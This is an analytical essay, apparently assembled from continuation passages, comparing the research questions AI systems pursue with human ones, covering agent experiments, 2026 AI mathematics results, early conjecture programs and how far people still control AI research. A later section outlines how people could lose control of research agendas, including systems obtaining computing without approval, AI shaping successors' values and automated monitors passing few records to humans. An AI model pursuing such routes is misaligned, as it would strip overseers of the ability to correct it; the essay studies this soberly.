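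The model mattered more for the details. When Fujimura switched from gpt-6.1-sol to Claude Opus 5.5 without changing what the instructions said about the area, the candidates were still about social problems. However, 14 of Claude's 15 candidates used Japanese institutions and data, while none of gpt-6.1-sol's did, although the instructions for both were in Japanese.

The run with no assigned research area comes closest to a free choice. The agent thought of two questions, picked one about the chance that people share a birthday when some birthdays are more common than others, and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours. This looks more like finishing an assignment than following an interest, but one run isn't enough to establish what AI systems are curious about.

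Naming a subject seems to affect agents much more than asking them to be original. Tang and Yang's agents were repeatedly told to be novel but mostly kept their initial questions. Perhaps a model can easily come up with a question about drinking water but has no subject to start from when asked for something "unlike anything seen before."

Instructions can also directly cause AI systems to agree with people. When Du and Chung's agents stopped to reconsider their work, they were often prompted to take the point of view of a human researcher in the field. The resulting overlap isn't evidence that the agents would have shared human interests without being told to.

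AI agents can make the same discovery as an independent human team after getting a hint about where to look. Du and Chung asked their agents to study subliminal learning, in which a model with a preference for cats, for example, generates lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picks up the preference. The agents found that the preference transfers most strongly when the trained part of the second model is neither very small nor very large. A human team reported the same result at about the same time. But Du and Chung had suggested looking at how the effect depends on the training settings, which include the size of the trained part.

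### Agents with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six language models three times each and told them they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Their only tools were a memory for notes and a way to message a human operator. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent ended each cycle by leaving a note for the next.

In seven of the 18 runs, the agent started a project of its own. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 began with how ants follow chemical trails, moved to the idea of a trail that warns other ants away, and turned that into an algorithm with equations and code. In four runs the agent experimented on itself, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature. The choice depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 started projects in every run, while Claude Opus 4.1 always philosophised about its own nature.

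In 11 of the 18 runs, the agents' main subject was themselves. This is the best evidence so far that AI systems might have interests of their own, but it isn't very strong. The prompt described each agent as autonomous and existing in cycles, required it to choose what to explore, and gave it almost nothing else to think about. Human writing is also full of stories about machines that wonder what they are, and Szeider thinks training data and model design probably explain the patterns better than real self-awareness does.

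Whether these questions are foreign to human science depends on how we describe them. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes first. No human scientist was asking whether Gemini would start with that message, but psychologists do study how well people can predict their own behaviour.

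Larger collections of AI-written papers could show what happens over longer periods, and *aiXiv* (2025) proposes a server for such papers. One system, FARS, ran for more than 417 hours and wrote over 166 papers. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) studied the first 103. Many topics appeared in short bursts and then faded. On a map that placed similar papers close together, the later papers spread into areas that had been nearly empty.

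The map contains only FARS's own papers, so this doesn't show that the machine was moving away from familiar topics. An area that is empty on the map could be full of human research. Pal and Mueller also warn that the map's shape can change with the settings used to draw it.

### Missing human questions or leaving them behind

AI systems could leave out most of the questions people pursue and still add few new ones. Suppose that people pursue 1,000 questions and AI systems pursue 100, of which 95 are also on the human list. Containment of the human agenda is then only 9.5%, but containment of the machine agenda is 95%.

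Present systems mostly ask questions that humans already ask, at least when the questions are described fairly broadly. In Tang and Yang's data, 89.5% of the ideas kept a question from the five starting papers. The other 10.5% were new only relative to those papers, and many of them probably appear elsewhere in the human literature. In automated research, the agents that were given only the area could have covered at most 36 of the 200 human tasks, or 18%, but the tasks they did choose all had familiar names.

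More specific descriptions give a more mixed result. The agents that had different topics and saw one another's proposals used 3,441 pairs of task and method. People used 2,871, so at least 570 of the agents' pairs were absent from the human papers. The real number must be higher, because the agents used only about half of the human pairs. These agents left the human agenda of 2026 in the sense that they combined known tasks and methods in ways that people had not.

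The new combinations might be opportunities that people overlooked, or people might have had good reasons to avoid them. To find out, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to judge 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The reviewers scored the chance of success on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Documents | AI proposals | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| With a match on the other side | 54 | 69 |
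| Without a match | 47 | 72 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. That is probably right for most of them. But the reviewers judged whether unfamiliar research would work by comparing it with research they knew, which puts good but strange ideas at a disadvantage. They also gave the AI proposals overall ratings 11 points below those of the human papers in both groups, so the gap was no larger for the unmatched proposals.

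### From these systems to a superintelligence

In the study by Zhong and colleagues, the two models trained before 2026 reached about 26% of the human level in matching ideas, while the four newer ones reached 14%. If this decline continued, much more capable systems would share hardly any ideas with people.

The line is weak evidence, though, because the six models came from six different developers and differed in many ways besides ability. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest, matched the most human ideas and got the lowest ratings from reviewers. Its proposals may have matched so often because they were vague, in which case the newer models' lower matching scores would be little evidence of their interests.

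A stronger reason for caution is that all these systems learned from human writing, so we should expect them to ask mostly human questions. A superintelligence might start the same way, but it could later learn from its own experiments and from papers by other machines. Answers lead to new questions, so small differences from human science can grow over time, but these systems had little time for this to happen. Fujimura's agents worked for less than 12 hours before finishing a draft, and even FARS ran for only about two and a half weeks.

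People also wrote the instructions. If one sentence can switch an agent from studying computer caches to studying drinking water, the agent's choice of subject depends heavily on that sentence. A superintelligence that set its own agenda would write its own instructions, and no experiment with a human-written prompt can show what those would be. The results apply better to a future in which people still give very capable systems a general direction.

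Nearly all the measures come from human research, which causes a different problem. Tang and Yang's list of next year's topics contains only topics that people took up, so a question far ahead of its time scores no better than nonsense. The test that Artiles and colleagues ran on the papers of 2025 has the same weakness. Zhong and colleagues labelled tasks and methods with a fixed vocabulary, so a task with no name would get either the nearest familiar label or none. Fujimura's agents had to discard or revise any question whose answer they couldn't check against public data, which would remove many of the strangest questions before anyone counted them.

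These studies are therefore much better at detecting human questions that machines miss than machine questions that people have never asked. This probably doesn't change the result much for present systems. The proposals that the researchers print in full are ordinary engineering, such as a better way to store data for a language model, and reviewers took 14% of the AI proposals for something other than AI work. But if a much more capable system began to ask unfamiliar questions, the same measures might make it look as if it had stopped having good ideas.

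The preference for easy questions seems more likely to last, because it doesn't depend on a system being weak. Any system that learns from a score has a reason to look for problems that can be scored, and greater ability may only let it improve the score faster. But what counts as easy would change. Today's agents choose satellite data because they can download it to a laptop. A system with its own telescopes and laboratories could collect its own data, and might find it easy to answer questions that no human scientist has had the equipment to investigate.

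Specialists could catch some of what the automatic measures miss by checking whether anyone had already asked a random sample of a system's questions. If they found no earlier version of 30 out of 100, about 30% of the system's questions would be new, give or take about nine percentage points of sampling error. They would still have to decide whether each of the 30 was a real question. The reviewers' doubts about the unmatched proposals show how hard that can be even when every word is familiar.

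## Mathematics, where machines answer questions that humans posed

Mathematicians have written down thousands of their open problems, so checking whether anyone has asked a question before is easier in mathematics than in most fields. Machine ability is also most advanced there. Mathematical research doesn't require telescopes or patients, so an inquirer who can prove theorems can take up almost any subject. In every field tested except mathematics, Tang and Yang's agents proposed less varied ideas than the human papers they started from. If machines were moving beyond human questions, we might expect to see it first in mathematics.

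In 2026, AI companies announced answers to hundreds of open problems. Mathematicians had stated those problems long before, and people gave them to the machines.

### Who posed the problems

In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A hundred points spaced one unit apart in a row give 99 such pairs, and a ten-by-ten grid with the same spacing gives 180. Erdős thought that the largest possible number of pairs for *n* points grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows faster than that. OpenAI said in a statement, which the website Human Progress reprinted, that it found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model.

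Soon afterwards, Google DeepMind said that its system AlphaProof Nexus had solved nine of 353 open problems from Erdős, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. Erdős wrote down thousands of questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom later collected them in a database. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), the transcript of a July panel at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Alex Kontorovich explains why such lists suit machines. Some old problems need only existing techniques and somebody with the right background to look at them. A machine that tries 1,000 problems and solves 1% of them produces ten good papers.

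Around the end of July, OpenAI released "Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science", the work of an early version of its model GPT-6 Astra. The company estimated that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at an existing model's prices, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. He noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems the model failed to solve. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

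In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI says it can break down in finite time. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours.

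Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it set its model to work on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Its reason for working on the fluid problem had little to do with fluids.

The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Some of the year's best-known claims, from this release and earlier ones, are:

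| Claim | Who posed the question | Standing in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The unit-distance conjecture is false | Paul Erdős, 1946 | Mathematicians have used its ideas in other work |
| A smooth three-dimensional flow can break down | The Clay Mathematics Institute, in its list of 2000 | The institute calls the problem "apparently" solved and wants further review |
| The unique games conjecture, about the limits of fast approximate computation, is true | Subhash Khot, 2002 | Not confirmed by mathematicians |
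| The free group factor problem, about infinite-dimensional algebra, has an answer | Francis Murray and John von Neumann, 1940s | Not confirmed by mathematicians |
| The Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | A weaker form of Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 | Not confirmed by mathematicians |

### Four thousand exam questions

The October manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, doesn't explain how the company chose them. The best account comes from the New York Times, as reported by the Czech broadcaster ČT24 in *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. Developers first tested their models on problems like those in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Once the models could solve these,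 a team at OpenAI compiled new test sets of unsolved problems from the hardest areas of research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* also reports that OpenAI expanded these evaluations because its models had reached the top of the existing tests.

So people chose the problems to test the models. A good test problem for a powerful model is precise, hard, and well enough known that solving it will impress people. Only problems that humans have already worked on are that well known. Kontorovich thinks AI companies value theorems because they are good advertising, and expects the companies to lose interest.

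The research company Epoch AI chose its problems more openly. According to its *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians proposed the problems in its open-problem collection, and an editorial board rejected any that fell below "Moderately Interesting". Serious attempts to solve each problem must also have failed. But Epoch accepts a problem only if a computer can verify the solution, which excludes any question whose best answer would be a new concept or a better explanation.

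None of this is machine science, since the systems didn't choose what to study. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the prompt told the model to "resolve it and present a full solution" even when a problem was open. Those instructions gave the model no opportunity to suggest a more worthwhile problem.

The model had more freedom within each problem. Someone trying to prove a theorem asks many smaller questions along the way, such as whether the statement holds in two dimensions or whether a quantity can ever be negative. These instrumental questions are the closest thing in the October release to questions that a machine posed itself. Most of them are still private, because OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups. If each group has one main manuscript, the other 350 of the 722 manuscripts contain companion arguments, alternative proofs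 or consequences of the main result. A few of these may answer questions that weren't on anybody's list.

### How much of it is right

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the 4,000 problems. The model's real success rate could be higher, because OpenAI may have left out some correct but minor results. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) describes the manuscripts as the results that the company judged significant enough to publish.

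OpenAI has supplied a complete proof of about 42% of the main results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In the remaining groups, of which there are more than 200, people have to check the main results by reading the argument. OpenAI warns that some of these may have problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts after a sign error was found in a proof and has revised another fourteen. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

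Even a proof in Lean can answer the wrong question. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), the art researcher Tanya Klowden and the mathematician Terence Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which states that for any whole number *n* above 2, no natural numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Fermat meant natural numbers starting from 1. If the version in Lean allows 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and the computer will correctly certify as false a statement that Fermat never made. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

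How the model found its answers is also in doubt. OpenAI told Scientific American that a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland's reply that such claims should count as unverified until other people can use the model. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, thinks it is still unclear whether mathematicians using AI models unknowingly gave the system information that helped it finish first. OpenAI denies having drawn on his unpublished work.

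These doubts are about how many human questions machines have answered and how much human help they had, not where the questions came from. Even if every proof in the October release turned out to be wrong, the 4,000 problems would still be a sample of what people wanted to know.

### When the list runs out

A fast enough system could soon attempt every question that people have written down. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems and invites people to have their AI agents work on them. If a system spent three hours on each, the average for OpenAI's results, one copy running continuously would need about 20 years, and a thousand copies would need about a week. Present models would fail on most of the problems, but at that speed the supply of good questions could start to matter more than the supply of proofs.

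Programs have been proposing mathematical questions since the 1970s. In 1976, Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, described a program called AM (Automated Mathematician). It started with about a hundred basic concepts, such as sets and equality, and some 250 rules of thumb for finding new concepts and judging how interesting they were. AM kept a list of tasks, scored each one by the strength of the reasons for doing it and the worth of the concepts involved, and carried out the one with the highest score.

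One of AM's rules of thumb was to look at cases where an operation gives extreme results. After AM had arrived at the idea of a number's divisors, the rule led it to numbers with very few. Only 1 has a single divisor, and the numbers with exactly two are the primes (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). AM then conjectured that every number is a product of primes in just one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). The rule also led it to numbers with unusually many divisors, such as 12 and 24. Lenat hadn't known that anyone studied these, but Srinivasa Ramanujan had written a long paper about them in 1915.

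AM therefore arrived at several human questions without having a list of them. But Lenat had written its rules, and he knew number theory. After its early successes, AM produced fewer concepts that he found worthwhile, and he concluded that rules suited to sets worked less well for the numbers AM had built from those sets. In 1984, the computer scientists Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the published account didn't match the program closely enough to show how much AM had done by itself.

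Graffiti, which the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, had more success with working mathematicians. It proposed inequalities about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Graffiti stored a collection of graphs and dropped any inequality that was false for any of them. Many of the remaining inequalities were dull, so Fajtlowicz added a test he called the Dalmatian heuristic. Under this test, a new upper limit on a quantity has to be tighter than every limit already on the list for at least one stored graph.

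Suppose the quantity is the average distance between two points, counted in lines. The list already has one limit, the greatest distance between any two points. The two new candidates are the independence number (the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them) and the total number of points.

| Graph | Average distance | Greatest distance | Independence number | Number of points |
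|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four points in a row | 1.67 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Five points, all joined to one another | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| One point joined to four others | 1.6 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Both candidates are true of all three graphs. The number of points is never lower than the greatest distance, so the first candidate adds nothing and Graffiti would drop it. The independence number gives a tighter bound for the four points in a row, so the second candidate stays. Graffiti did conjecture that the average distance is never more than the independence number, and Fan Chung published a proof in 1988. Other mathematicians wrote dozens of papers on Graffiti's conjectures.

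The Dalmatian heuristic tests only whether a statement adds information to what the program already has, without reference to human tastes. Wolfram's test for the named theorems of logic is similar. But Fajtlowicz chose the quantities to compare and decided which conjectures to circulate to other mathematicians.

Recent systems use language models to write the statements. LeanConjecturer, which Naoto Onda and colleagues described in 2025, prompts a model with files from Lean's library of mathematics to produce new theorems in the same area. From 40 files it generated 12,289 statements, and a filter kept the 3,776 that Lean could read and that a standard automatic tool couldn't prove. This is a low standard for how interesting a statement is, but Onda's team wanted the statements mainly for training other systems.

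In another 2025 project, George Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write and improve small programs that score how interesting a mathematical concept is. A search guided by the best of these programs rediscovered more of elementary number theory than searches guided by scores that people had written. Because success meant rediscovering known mathematics, the method teaches a machine to share human mathematical interests.

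Neither project tested whether mathematicians wanted to work on the new questions, as they had wanted to work on Graffiti's. Thezvi writes that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, though he doesn't expect this to last long. Machines have had some influence on how existing questions are ranked. The October results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, and Leech and colleagues note that AI systems drew up that ranking.

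### What mathematicians wanted from the answers

People working on the same mathematical problem as a machine may want something other than a solution. At the congress panel, Akshay Venkatesh questioned whether proof is the central activity of mathematics. He compared his work to storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar.

Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, thinks this explains why Fermat's last theorem is interesting and Goldbach's conjecture is much less so. Both are short statements about whole numbers with no obvious use. But work on Fermat's led to new mathematics. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians trying to prove it had to deal with number systems in which factorisation isn't unique. If we allow numbers that include √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of the four factors breaks down further. Understanding such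 systems became a large part of modern number theory. The proof, in the 1990s, connected two areas that had seemed unrelated.

On this view, asking whether Fermat's last theorem is true was partly a way of asking what we would have to understand in order to know. A machine could answer the first question without answering the second. Klowden and Tao call proofs of this kind "odorless". Such a proof resembles a well-written human one and may pass a computer check, but it gives little sense of why the result holds or where else the argument might work.

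Some of the October manuscripts seem to fit the description. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. But within a week of the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, Kontorovich says, people had used its ideas to settle the seemingly unrelated sum-product problem. Machine proofs can therefore give people the understanding they wanted, but they don't always do so, even when they are correct.

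More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of the field. AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians that advises AI companies, has told those companies that it does not endorse testing closed models on hard open problems. Once a machine has solved such a problem, nobody can pursue it in the same way again. Scott Aaronson, quoted by thezvi, writes that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof of the unique games conjecture for as long as he had known her. If the machine's proof of the conjecture is right, the question is no longer open for people to work on, although nobody had lost interest in it.

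Human questions may change in other ways too. Venkatesh doesn't see why a machine couldn't produce something he found interesting, but he expects machines to change mathematicians' idea of what is interesting very quickly. He therefore thinks it may make little sense to list what people value now and ask whether machines can do it. Klowden and Tao expect mathematicians to pay more attention to matters that are harder to check automatically, such as the reasons for pursuing a result or the evidence for an unproved guess. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October similarly concluded that the relative merits of different kinds of mathematical work are changing fast, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). If they are right, humans and machines could come to pursue different questions even while machines kept proving the sort of theorem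 that people used to prove.

The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that hundreds of mathematicians have signed, warns that questions suited to AI methods may get priority as technology companies become more involved in mathematics. Mathematicians would then shift towards those questions, with universities short of money and companies offering to collaborate. Human and machine research agendas would match better, but partly because people had given up questions they preferred.

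### Theorems that interest nobody

Klowden and Tao think the difficulty of proving theorems used to keep dull ones out of journals. When every proof took painstaking work, mathematicians worked on problems that their community found interesting, and few had to ask what "interesting" meant. If proofs become easy to produce, machines could write many papers that are correct and new but add nothing to anyone's understanding.

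There are enough dull theorems to overwhelm the mathematical literature. Any correct sum is a theorem, and there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to add one ten-digit number to another. In the 1970s, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam estimated that mathematicians published about 200,000 theorems a year. At that rate, publishing all of these sums would take about 400 trillion years.

This way of counting is a little unfair, because anyone who can add already has a method that covers every sum. Chess is a better example because its theorems are hard as well as numerous. Each legal position has a theorem stating whether White can force a win, Black can, or neither can. There are more than 10⁴⁴ positions, and nobody knows a general way to find the result that is much better than searching through the possible moves. But people care about very few of these theorems, such as the one for the starting position,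 and the great majority concern positions that will never occur in a game.

So most provable theorems, picked at random, do interest nobody, but we can be less sure of this for any particular theorem. Kontorovich points out that nothing in the universe seemed to depend on Fermat's last theorem. He adds that people could just as easily have dismissed the question of whether Euclid's axiom about parallel lines follows from his other axioms. That question occupied people for two thousand years and led to the geometry that Einstein used in his theory of gravity. When someone first asked it, an onlooker would have had no good way to tell it apart from a question that led nowhere.

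Whether a machine would prove theorems that people find dull depends on what it is rewarded for. A system rewarded for the number of theorems it proved could go on proving simple sums forever, so its builders would have to exclude routine results. A system rewarded for finding shorter descriptions of its data, as in Schmidhuber's proposal, would gain nothing from describing chess positions one at a time, so it would look for a rule that covered many of them.

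Practice is a more likely reason. LeanConjecturer's statements are useful for training even if nobody wants to know whether they are true, much as a student learns algebra from exercises that thousands of others have already done. A system might prove billions of theorems this way and keep none of them. By a simple count, these theorems would make up almost all of its mathematical agenda, and human mathematicians would be interested in hardly any of them.

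A machine might also find some theorems interesting for reasons that people don't share. Kontorovich doubts that theorems have "intrinsic value in the universe", and says that mathematicians are the ones who value them. If he is right, other minds could value different ones. Klowden and Tao compare human and artificial intelligence to planets. People can care most about the Earth while accepting that another planet would matter just as much to whoever lived there.

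Some of the theorems that mattered to a machine would probably be about itself. When a system that depends on its own software changes a program, it has a reason to prove that the new version still does what the old one did. No journal would publish millions of such proofs, but people who relied on the system would want to know if one failed.

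## How control and division of labour could join or separate the two agendas

What an inquirer studies depends on who sets the goals, who pays for the work and who judges the results, as well as on what the inquirer finds interesting. A system with the goal of proving a million theorems about its own software would, at present, have to get the computing time from people. Similarly, a biologist who loves beetles may spend her career on cancer drugs because a drug company pays her salary.

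As long as people do all three, machines will work on human questions, even if they might prefer others. In September 2026, two leading AI companies described how far this was still true of their own research.

### Who sets the questions now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, the company's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in its research organisation. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share.

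That share is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of text a model writes. The instruction "Study malaria next" takes only a few tokens but could commit a laboratory to ten years of work. An agent could make every important decision and still devote nearly all its output to code. OpenAI's figures on supervision are more informative. In over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone intervened at least once.

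Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that on the scale Anthropic used, "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The figure therefore doesn't show that Claude chooses the questions. At the next level of the scale, a system would identify the problem, devise and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. Anthropic said that none of the work it measured had reached that level.

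Both companies were describing themselves. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. According to the website Globaia, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, assessed the company's research in October and concluded that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Anthropic had also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety. Outsiders therefore can't yet confirm the broad outline of Anthropic's agenda.

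### The smaller questions

Machines already choose many of the smaller questions that arise in pursuing a human goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which people gave Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing, though their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

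People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed every experiment. If agents ask 500 smaller questions to answer one that a person set, people have chosen about 0.2% of the questions. Described broadly, though, the agents are working on a human question. The 500 smaller questions are all instrumental, so they would have no purpose if people stopped caring about the original one.

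Models are also getting better at deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued an unproductive direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, so this doesn't show that models generally choose better than researchers.

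### What would have to change

For machines to set their own agenda, most or all of these things would have to happen:

- People give a system instructions so broad that it has to find its own problems, or they let it write its own instructions. (One sentence can already move an agent from computer caches to drinking water.)
- The system gets computers and laboratories that it can use without approval for each project, perhaps because it earns the money to pay for them.
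- People stop judging the results, or judge only the few that other AI systems pass on to them.
- AI systems decide what their successors learn to value. Otherwise people could correct an agenda they disliked in the next model.

People could lose control of the research agenda without ever deciding to hand it over. Machines already do nearly all of the judging in checks for dangerous behaviour. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and that about 50 of them go on to a person. If a research funder adopted the same arrangement, an AI system would read 100,000 proposals and send 50 to a committee, which would choose ten. The committee would make every final decision without seeing 99.95% of the proposals.

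*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track such changes in AI research. One is to measure the share of spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than labour. A rising share would suggest that machines were doing more of the work, but it wouldn't show who chose the questions. Even if a telescope takes up most of an observatory's budget, astronomers still decide where to point it. Chan and colleagues also ask whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps up with its pace, which is closer to the question of control.

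Human control also ties machine research only to the interests of the people in control. A company that owned most of the world's research machines could use all of them to improve its own products. Every question on the machine agenda would then be a human question, but the agenda would still leave out malaria, dinosaurs and most of what scientists elsewhere want to know.

### Dividing the work

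Even if people and machines wanted exactly the same answers, they might still work on different questions to avoid duplicating effort.

Suppose there are two types of question, A and B. In an hour, a machine can answer 100 questions of type A or 10 of type B, while a person can answer one of either type. The machine is better at both, but people can still contribute, because the machine gives up ten type A answers for each type B answer it produces, while a person gives up only one. Because people give up less, economists say they have a comparative advantage in type B.

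Suppose there are 10 machine hours and 100 human hours available:

| How they spend the time | Type A answers | Type B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both divide their hours equally between the types | 550 | 100 |
| Machines do only A and people do only B | 1,000 | 100 |

Specialising produces 450 extra type A answers without losing any type B answers. It also cuts the effort-weighted overlap between the two agendas from 100% to zero, although nobody's interests have changed. Someone who saw only the specialised arrangement might wrongly conclude that machines had no interest in type B questions.

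The separation is complete only because 100 type B answers were enough. If everyone wanted 150, people could supply 100 and the machines would have to spend five of their ten hours on the other 50. The machines would then spend half their effort on type B questions, and people would spend all of theirs, so the overlap would be 50%.

The form type B might take in practice depends on where machines have the smallest lead over people. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, thinks people are still better at several things, including the hands-on judgment that experiments need and recognising which questions are important rather than merely tractable. Anthropic similarly says people have a comparative advantage "for now" in research taste, which includes choosing problems.

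If people specialise in choosing problems, dividing the work makes the two agendas match, because people pick the questions and machines answer them. This is the opposite of the effect in the table. Much programming already works this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes software engineering as deciding, executing and delivering. He argues that AI is compressing only the executing, which was perhaps a third of the work to begin with.

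So the two agendas separate if people and machines divide the work by subject, and stay together if they divide it by stage. Dividing it by stage lasts only while people are relatively good at choosing questions. OpenAI expects that as automation progresses, researchers will spend more of their effort on whatever is hardest to automate, and nobody knows whether that will always be choosing questions.

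### When machine hours are plentiful

Comparative advantage identifies the work that people should do if they do any, but it doesn't guarantee that the work is worth much. In the example, an hour of human research produces one type B answer, which a machine could produce in six minutes. That hour of human work saves $10 if a machine hour costs $100, but only ten cents if a machine hour costs $1.

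The example also assumed that machine time was scarce. Suppose people and machines together have 10,000 type A questions and 1,000 type B questions to answer. Human help is useful if there are only ten machine hours, but with 200, the machines can spend 100 hours on each type and answer everything. There may always be more questions for machines to work on, but if they take the most valuable ones first, the time that a person saves them will be worth less and less.

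Machines may remain unable to answer some questions on their own. Narayanan points out that testing a medical treatment often takes thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. But a trial needs most of those people as patients, who would be essential to the research without helping to choose its questions.

People may go on doing research even after their work no longer adds useful answers. Norelli (2023), in *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, describes science as "a playful pursuit of our curiosity" and quotes the physicist Nicola Cabibbo, who asked why anyone should study a problem that is no fun to solve. People still climb mountains that have a cable car to the top, and they still play chess, though programs have beaten the best players for decades.

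Playful research would probably survive better in fields where it is cheap. A mathematician can ignore the machine's proof and look for her own with a pencil, but nobody is likely to pay for a second particle accelerator so that physicists can enjoy rediscovering a particle.

If people repeated questions that machines had solved, machines would already have pursued everything on the human agenda, but people and machines might share no questions at any given moment. If people stopped doing research altogether, there would be no human agenda to compare with the machine one.

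### Studying the answers

People could also take up new questions about the machines' research. In *The Evolution of Human Science*, Ted Chiang's story for *Nature*, the scientists who stay do this work. Some decipher metahuman publications, and experiments have confirmed one interpretation of ten-year-old papers on the genetics of tissue compatibility. Others take apart metahuman devices to learn the physical principles behind them. A third group observes metahuman laboratories from a distance and argues about the neutrinos coming from a collider under the Gobi Desert.

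The metahumans presumably don't ask why their own collider emits neutrinos, because they built it. Their science has therefore given people questions that aren't on the metahuman agenda. The two agendas overlap more if we describe the questions more broadly. A person who takes apart a metahuman appliance to learn how matter behaves inside it is asking something metahumans must have asked before they designed it.

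Chiang's narrator considers the objection that human research is a waste of time, like Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could get European steel tools. He thinks the comparison would be fairer if humans were competing with metahumans, which in the story they aren't. He also thinks people may notice uses that metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that would let adults gradually raise their intelligence to the metahuman level. Metahumans don't need one, so they might never think to look for it.

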